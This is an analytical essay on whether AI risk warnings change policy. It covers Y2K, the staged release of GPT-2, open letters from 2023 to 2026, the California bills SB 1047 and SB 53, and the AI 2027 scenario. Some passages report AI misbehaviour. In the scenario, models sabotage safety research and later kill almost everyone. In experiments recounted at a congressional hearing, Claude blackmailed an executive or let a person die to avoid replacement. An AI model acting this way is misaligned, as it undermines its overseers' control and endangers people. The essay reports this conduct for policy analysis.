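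The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it can be to recognise an averted disaster. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banking, power and transport. The warning was unusually specific, with a known flaw, a certain date and an obvious remedy. Common estimates put worldwide spending on repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. Few serious failures occurred when the date came. In one, a date error at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

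Many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Engineers replied that the repairs had worked. They could show that the flaw was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching programs fail, but this did not show how much of the spending was necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries and small organisations that had done little also had few serious problems. He argued that leaving many systems alone and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper.

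His comparison of those who prepared with those who did not is the right kind of test, but it doesn't settle the matter. Countries that did little tended to depend less on old software, and they could use programs that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. The repairs probably prevented some serious failures, while much of the other work was probably unnecessary. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the money went to each.

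Such a comparison would be even harder for AI. If developers delayed a model and no disaster followed, no one could observe what would have happened if they had released it.

### GPT-2

AI has no known equivalent of the swine flu programme, in which a government spent heavily to guard against a disaster that did not come, and the nearest case is much smaller.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It released only a small version, less than a tenth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI gave neither a date nor a probability for these harms. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

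Many newspapers reported that the model was "too dangerous to release", a phrase that did not appear in the announcement. Some researchers accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from checking its work. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI released the original full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

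The harms OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 did not appear on any visible scale. In that sense the warning was a false alarm, but it was tentative, and OpenAI delayed the full release by only nine months. The delay probably prevented little, since outsiders could rebuild the model before the nine months were up. The type of danger was still real. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later models, though it thought this had gained them little audience.

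Opponents of later warnings have for years cited GPT-2 as proof that developers exaggerate, much as they now cite the revised dates of the scenario *AI 2027*. The 2019 model proved fairly harmless, but that is weak evidence about its successors, which can do far more. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 gave outsiders no way to tell when it had been proved wrong.

It is also unclear whether GPT-2 has made any institution less willing to act. OpenAI became more restrictive with its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 only through an online service it controlled. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials who remember GPT-2 trust later warnings less. Mengesha (2026) states in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false positives "erode credibility and generate pressure to relax standards", but does not test this on AI developers or their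 regulators. The claim may well be true, though the evidence so far comes from research on tornado and flood warnings and from laboratory experiments, and it is mixed.

### Do developers advertise danger?

Critics also distrust warnings about AI for reasons other than past errors. Some suspect that companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, complained in 2021 of "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and presents them as threats. In 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, accused large companies of encouraging fears of extinction in the hope of regulation that would burden their smaller, open-source competitors.

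The companies do have these incentives. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the publicity over GPT-2, although there is no evidence that the warning attracted the money. OpenAI said it put GPT-3 behind a paid service because this would make misuse easier to stop and help pay for research. Since the decision served both safety and revenue, we cannot tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

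But a motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false, and is mainly a reason to check it. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the American sociologist Allan Mazur analysed 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from fluoridation to the pesticide DDT, to find how the true ones had differed from the false ones from the start. He considered who first raised the alarm, how biased its main supporters were and how the press covered it. The marketing theory does not explain why some of the best-known warnings about AI come from academics with no model to sell.

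People can also judge a warning by how much the person giving it loses by doing so. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses game theory to study an authority that can order an evacuation and residents who decide whether to obey. If the authority loses nothing by issuing orders, it may issue them too freely, and residents learn to ignore them. Residents are more likely to comply if they know that the authority can detect threats more clearly, or if it loses more by issuing each order.

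By that reasoning, an executive's remark that AI might end civilisation is weak evidence that the executive is sincere, because the speaker loses almost nothing by making it. A company that withholds a finished model gives stronger evidence because it gives up sales, but the publicity may be worth more than those sales, or the model may be too expensive to run for many customers. Outsiders do not need to guess at motives when a warning contains a claim they can test. If a developer reports that its model has found a flaw in a bank's software, the bank's engineers can look for the flaw themselves, and if they find it they need to repair it even if the announcement was also meant as advertising.

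## What have general statements of AI danger achieved?

Many of the best-known warnings about AI, usually open letters with long lists of signatures, name a danger without giving a date, a mechanism or a trigger. Nobody can check a statement that AI might one day cause human extinction the way engineers can check a reported software flaw.

In 2023, two general letters about AI danger appeared within ten weeks of each other, and several governments then set up new institutions. This is the best test of whether institutions act only on detailed warnings, because if they did, the letters should have had no effect.

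### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, with a government moratorium if the companies refused. This request was much clearer than their description of the danger, which consisted mostly of questions, such as whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

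No major developer paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticised the letter, and nothing suggests that it changed OpenAI's plans. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, was setting up his own AI company, xAI, which he announced in July.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the other statement on 30 May. In its single sentence of 22 words, the signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among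 them. None of the three had signed the pause letter, but they could easily agree to this sentence because it didn't commit them to anything.

Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, shared the statement online and said the government was "looking very carefully" at the risk, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He did not propose a new regulator. Hayward (2023) described the government's approach as "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*.

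### What governments did next

Officials cited both statements. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter with a letter of their own. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They called for a world summit and promised rules for the large models behind chatbots. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

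At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Newswav also reported that Sunak had reached an agreement with technology firms on vetting models before release. Sunak turned an existing government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which hires researchers and tests frontier models. The summit counts as attention and the institute as preparation.

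The United States went a little further. In July 2023 seven companies accepted a voluntary limit by promising the White House that they would have their models tested before release. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain amount of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order was binding, but it did not stop anyone from building a model. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American AI safety institute, created the same week as the order, survived under a new name.

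The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is a stronger example. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. So at least one binding law followed a vague warning, and the law's negotiators had publicly endorsed that warning's core message. The letter was not the only cause, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute credits the letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk", but the institute is not a neutral judge of its own letter.

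### Was it the statements or ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By one estimate it had 100 million users two months later, and politicians could try it for themselves. They would probably have taken up AI as an issue in 2023 even without open letters.

The order of events supports this explanation. Sunak's government promised £100 million for its AI taskforce in April 2023, before the extinction statement, and he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before it appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* notes that the White House press secretary laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before a federal research plan called for work on "existential risk". But the White House published that plan a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused the change.

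Demonstrations also seem to have influenced Biden's order a lot. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, which Musk, Stephen Hawking and thousands of others signed. No government set up an AI safety institute in response. The statements of 2023 were about as vague, but by then leaders had seen what AI could do.

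ChatGPT was probably the main reason leaders paid attention to AI, but the statements and their famous signatories helped persuade some leaders to take catastrophe seriously. ChatGPT gave politicians more immediate worries, such as cheating in schools, false news and lost jobs. Yet Sunak built his summit around the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models, and he quoted the extinction statement when he explained why.

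The institutions set up in 2023 have since produced more specific warnings. On 29 November 2026 the heads of the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, wrote to the prime minister that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. They also gave figures on how far companies already use AI to develop new models. As with disease surveillance, the institute could give such warnings only after the government had paid for it.

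### The statements of 2025 and July 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asked for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Unlike the scenario *AI 2027*, the statement does not explain how superintelligence would cause harm. More than 134,000 people have signed it. No government has adopted the ban, although Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for a ban in September 2026.

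In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the next major statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the text, which Clark reprints in *Import AI 467*, they warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing down if necessary.

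The request is narrower than a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories did not want a pause. It also leaves a lot open. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the signatories did not define the tools. Others can make a vague statement more specific later. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance.

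Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Members of Congress also responded. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer called for mandatory rules. But he also cited recent cases in which AI models had hacked real organisations, so it is hard to say how much the statement itself influenced him.

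### The insiders' warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Their warnings included a rough date and a probability, which the statements of 2023 lacked, but did not explain how the catastrophe would happen.

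Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that it gave regulators nothing to act on, because Coxon had not named a project to shut down, a law to pass or an executive who had ignored signs of danger. She expected the post to cause more anxiety than change. Her criticism is mostly fair, though in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, Curi (2026) notes that Coxon did suggest a pause in AI development.

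Congress responded at once, but mainly by talking. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action. Some wanted a select committee on AI, and others a "kill switch" in every system. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators. He was already planning a bill to ban superintelligence, which *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) had reported four days before Coxon's post.

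Others did not believe the warning. A senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried more about losing to China, according to Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

The House had only four working days left before the November elections. The day after Coxon's post, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) carried critics' accusations that Congress was ignoring the danger. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's main negotiations on AI safety had stalled by 29 September.

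A Senate dispute that same day casts doubt on the idea, suggested by Forlini's objection, that Congress needed a more specific warning. Senator Mark Warner offered a detailed bill to create an AI Safety Board. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes how Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws.

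Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so this was a poor test of how many senators supported the bill. But it shows they already had a specific response to consider. They disagreed about who should regulate and how strictly, and a more precise description of the danger would not have settled that.

Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and technology executives had signed. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and leaves open whether the steps it lists should become law. It came three weeks after Coxon's post, but also after a summer of hacking incidents, so the post may not have been the main cause.

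In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement is specific about who is at fault, but it is no clearer than the others about what will happen or when. By early December its visible effect was publicity.

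### When leaders give the warnings

Political leaders have also begun to issue general warnings. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims.

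Burnham spoke the day after the AI Security Institute sent its letter, but he already had his plan, which *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described in September. The institute's warning may have made his language stronger. The compact is still a proposal, so it counts as attention. It may meet resistance, because the United States urged G20 members in September to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated a dedicated British AI law should wait for international principles.

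The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that a runaway increase in AI capability could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment think tank called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay is evidence that some people in the party take the danger seriously, but it does not restrict any developer.

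### Why few binding limits followed

The table sorts the main responses by level. A general statement came before each of them, though other causes were usually at work too.

| Level of action | After the 2023 statements | After the 2026 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bletchley summit | Senate briefing, proposed Manchester Compact |
| Preparation | UK and US safety institutes | White House task force on AI |
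| Voluntary limits | Testing promises by seven companies | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities |
| Binding limits | US executive order (revoked), parts of the EU's AI Act | No national law in the United States or Britain |

Vague warnings therefore do achieve something, but their effect weakens as the response becomes more burdensome. Governments can hold a summit or set up a testing institute without anyone agreeing on how the catastrophe would happen. But a law that can stop a company from releasing a product creates clear losers, who will ask for proof.

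*Pacing the Frontier* gives another reason. Each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so even those that believe the warning will wait for the others. Axios adds that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic halted some development over safety concerns in 2026 but resumed after adding safeguards. The federal government has a voluntary review of new models under a June 2026 executive order.

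Congress may still act. Many Democrats said in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and they won both houses in November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Comparing two California bills helps separate the effect of how much a law demands from the effect of how detailed the warning behind it is. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both dealt with catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks, and neither depended on a forecast of when a catastrophe would happen or how likely it was.

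| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required, and the developer must publish and follow it |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

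OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did prominent California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. After Wiener weakened the bill, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53.

Newsom seems to have signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 mainly because it placed a lighter burden on developers. He explained the veto partly by arguing that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection applies to SB 53 too, since it uses the same computing-power threshold and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

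The evidence had also changed, however. In 2024 Newsom complained that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading, and he asked a group of experts to advise the state. They reported in June 2025 that evidence of serious risks had grown, and recommended more disclosure and incident reporting. SB 53 follows much of that advice. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports give officials more specific warnings than the general ones that led to the law.

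## Have AI scenarios and dated forecasts changed policy?

SB 53 did not depend on a forecast of when a catastrophe would happen, and the open letters gave hardly any dates. A few forecasters have tried to provide dates, most famously in the scenario *AI 2027*. If detail made governments act, *AI 2027* should have achieved more than the 22-word extinction statement.

### A story told month by month

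*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a scenario about AI that begins in mid-2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasts at OpenAI before he resigned, and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, published it with three co-authors on 3 April 2025.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains its plot and how the team wrote it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In early 2027, AI models at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, are close to doing all of its programming. China steals the leading model, which narrows the American lead. The models then speed up research on their own successors, and by December 2027 they are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the models are sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks a memo to *The New York Times*.

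A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design and are lucky enough to avoid that outcome.

The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They also published numerical forecasts of computing power, the AI's goals, when AI would automate programming and how fast AI would improve after that. Some of these shaped the story, such as the estimates of computing power, which the team made early and copied in. The timing forecasts came later and mostly explained dates already in the story. A plot with dozens of connected events is much harder to update than a numerical forecast. Lifland says that moving events to 2028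 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little, although Kokotajlo's own estimate had slipped by a year before publication.

*AI 2027* is very specific about the event and its timing, and it includes many numerical forecasts. The event would put everyone on Earth at risk, but the paper does not recommend a response. The authors wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy.

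### What the date meant

*AI 2027* is named for the single year in which its authors thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, were later. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post from AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs.

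The most likely year for AGI to arrive can differ from the median year. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70 percent chance that 2027 will end without AGI. A forecaster who puts the most likely year in a title should therefore expect to look wrong, even if every probability is sound.

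In *Introducing AI 2027*, posted on Astral Codex Ten at the launch, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast, answered "Sort of no", and reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028. But far more people see a title than read a blog post about it. Lifland thinks the name helped make readers focus on the date more than the team had expected.

### More persuasive but less probable

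Lifland says a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. But its probability falls quickly with each added event:

| Event added to the story | Chance, if the earlier events happen | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates programming by the end of 2027 | 30% | 30% |
| China steals the leading model | 50% | 15% |
| The company keeps racing despite signs of danger | 60% | 9% |
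| The AI has the particular goals described | 15% | 1.35% |

The first three percentages in the middle column are invented. The last falls in the 10 to 20 percent range that Lifland remembers the authors assigning to their choice of goals.

People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries to break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though relations could also break off without an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break,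 which made it easier to picture.

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger because one story about it is improbable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction" and points out in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the future is far more likely to differ from the scenario than to match it. The same is true of any equally detailed story in which AI turns out well. If 20 other stories ended just as badly, each had a 1 percent chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance of disaster in the example would be about 21 percent.

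A scenario can also be unrealistic because it leaves out unlikely events. Lifland imagines a 3 percent chance each month that some extraordinary event happens. The chance of at least one in two years is then about 52 percent, but an author who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month would never include one. He thinks the team probably included too few surprises, though each additional one would have given critics something else to call far-fetched.

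A scenario can be useful even if its details are wrong, as the Hurricane Pam exercise was to rescue crews. For policy, it matters more whether readers take the scenario as a reason to prepare for a range of dangers or as a prediction of one.

### Readers in Washington

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* (also noted in Axios' *First look*) and mentioned it in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. When asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too.

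In the scenario, China steals the best American model. The scenario included no recommendations, so readers had to work out a response, and some could reasonably conclude that the United States should develop AI faster. Marcus complains that many of the scenario's ideas turned up in Washington's talking points, and that it served as marketing for the companies racing to build AGI.

The next place to look for its influence is a House hearing on 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after publication. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes members as far better informed than they would have been a few months earlier. The full transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that nobody mentioned *AI 2027*. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

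Some of the scenario's main ideas did come up. Representative Nathaniel Moran said AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, perhaps in ways people could not control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network called that stage "the very clear red line in which the danger starts". Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems.

But the committee had other sources for these ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that AI like "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Two members asked about experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed a fictional executive or let a fictional person die to avoid being replaced. Representative Neal Dunn asked whether his computer might use his banking data against him. The experiments' influence on the hearing was much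 clearer than that of any scenario.

Clark's date did affect one exchange. When Representative Ro Khanna asked how soon the government needed standard tests for dangerous abilities, Clark said within a year, because powerful AI might arrive soon after. But he thought it was too early to decide whether outside testing should be mandatory, since nobody had yet agreed on the tests.

Three possible results of the hearing are worth checking:

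- **New bills.** On the day of the hearing, the committee's leaders introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi was also working on an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AGI to share human values and obey the law. The first bill was about foreign rivals, and the second was still only a plan.
- **State laws.** Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Clark told the committee that time was so short that states should remain free to act if Congress did not. Six days later the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. However, many opponents were mainly concerned about children, artists and the powers of the states.
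- **Federal testing.** In July the White House published an AI Action Plan, which was mostly about building AI faster. It also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to assess frontier models for national security risks. Clark had asked for more money for such testing, but the centre was already doing some of it.

None of these can be confidently traced to *AI 2027*, and no federal limit on frontier models followed. The scenario probably made AGI a more familiar subject in Washington.

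### Testing dates and stories

Committee members had heard so many warnings that the hearing cannot show which ones had an effect. Experiments can isolate the effect of a date or a story, but so far they have found only small responses.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in an AI forecast affects public attitudes. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read forecasts that transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes the economy, would arrive by 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, while a control group read no forecast. The forecasts led people to expect automation somewhat sooner, but a nearer date had little effect on their worry about jobs or their support for measures such as retraining and a basic income.

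This is good evidence that a close date does not alarm the public by itself, but weaker evidence about officials, who may need a date to decide whether a law or a testing programme can be ready in time. Participants also read about lost jobs rather than catastrophe, and a single short text may have much less effect than months of news.

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and others were more neutral. The researchers measured whether legislators' offices followed links to further material or showed interest in a webinar. Stories and expert information each raised engagement by roughly 30 percent relative to the neutral message, and neither did clearly better than the other.

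A story can therefore get a legislator's attention about as well as expert information can, even on a technical subject. But a click takes only a few seconds and doesn't commit the legislator to anything. The emails were about ordinary AI policy, and the researchers sent them before ChatGPT made the subject familiar. The experiment doesn't show how the same legislators would vote on a bill that the industry opposed, or whether a catastrophic story would work as well as an everyday one.

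In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages about different harms in a survey of 1,063 Americans. The messages were of similar length, with three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was most compelling and which was least.

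Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. These rankings do not measure how many people would sign a petition or contact their representative, or how much a better message would increase that number.

The study's title suggests that concrete warnings work better than vague ones, but its design cannot establish that, because a message about jobs differs from one about extinction in subject, distance and plausibility as well as concreteness. Low scores also do not necessarily mean that people are unconcerned. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people are worried about losing control of AI, and their earlier survey of five countries found 57 percent worried about jobs.

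They argue that voters who care about nearer harms will demand laws that also reduce the larger risks. That is plausible when one measure, such as a duty to report incidents, serves both purposes. But a law to protect children from chatbots may do nothing about an AI model that can design a virus. The study also offers little evidence about officials who act on classified briefings or expert advice, and who may give public opinion little weight.

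### The revised dates

A date also lets critics say a warning has failed, sometimes long before the date arrives. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and that his estimate was now around 2030. Marcus declared the scenario "officially" postponed. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt he had been told a false story.

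The authors added a note to the website that month explaining that 2027 had been only the most likely year. In January 2026, after several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction, AI Futures Project published a history of the forecasts. Some reporters had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from a new one, which made the change look larger than it was. Others had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The authors admitted that they had not displayed their medians very prominently.

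Krishnan's complaint is partly fair. The title was bound to attract attention to the year, and a busy official could easily have taken it as a firm prediction. But the authors had never been confident in 2027. Their median forecasts changed much less than the headlines suggested and soon began to move the other way.

| When Kokotajlo gave the estimate | Date by which he thought AGI had a 50 percent chance |
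|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo (2026) explained that AI agents had improved at programming faster than the team expected. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reported that he had returned close to the view he held when he published *AI 2027*, and by late November thought AI would more likely than not surpass every human expert before 2029. A week earlier, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) had reported that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

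Patel's introduction also shows how readily people turn a probability into a date. Patel says Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance of such AI before 2029, then remarks that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo's opponent in the debate, Ege Erdil, put the chance at about 20 percent. The two agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needed a plan either way.

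### Has *AI 2027* cried wolf?

*AI 2027* places the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027, so the scenario can't yet be called a false alarm. It is detailed enough for people to compare it with actual progress in AI. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent of that pace, AI would automate programming by mid-2027.

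Other predictions were less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government brings China's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes computing power, which does not seem to have happened. The authors also overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow, at least on the survey they had chosen to measure it. But they were about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind, since they later estimated the gap at seven months.

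In August the forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, and no longer apply if governments slow it down. This condition is reasonable, but it could make it harder to judge later whether the forecasts were right, just as repairs made it harder to judge the warnings about the year 2000 problem.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that models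 would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Todd's results weaken the charge that forecasters of rapid progress raised false alarms. Most people expected too little progress, and a government that makes the same mistake may lose the lead time it needs. But Todd scored only forecasts of ability and revenue. Rapid progress makes the early part of *AI 2027* more credible, though it doesn't show that AI models will acquire hostile goals or seize power. Lifland himself puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 percent.

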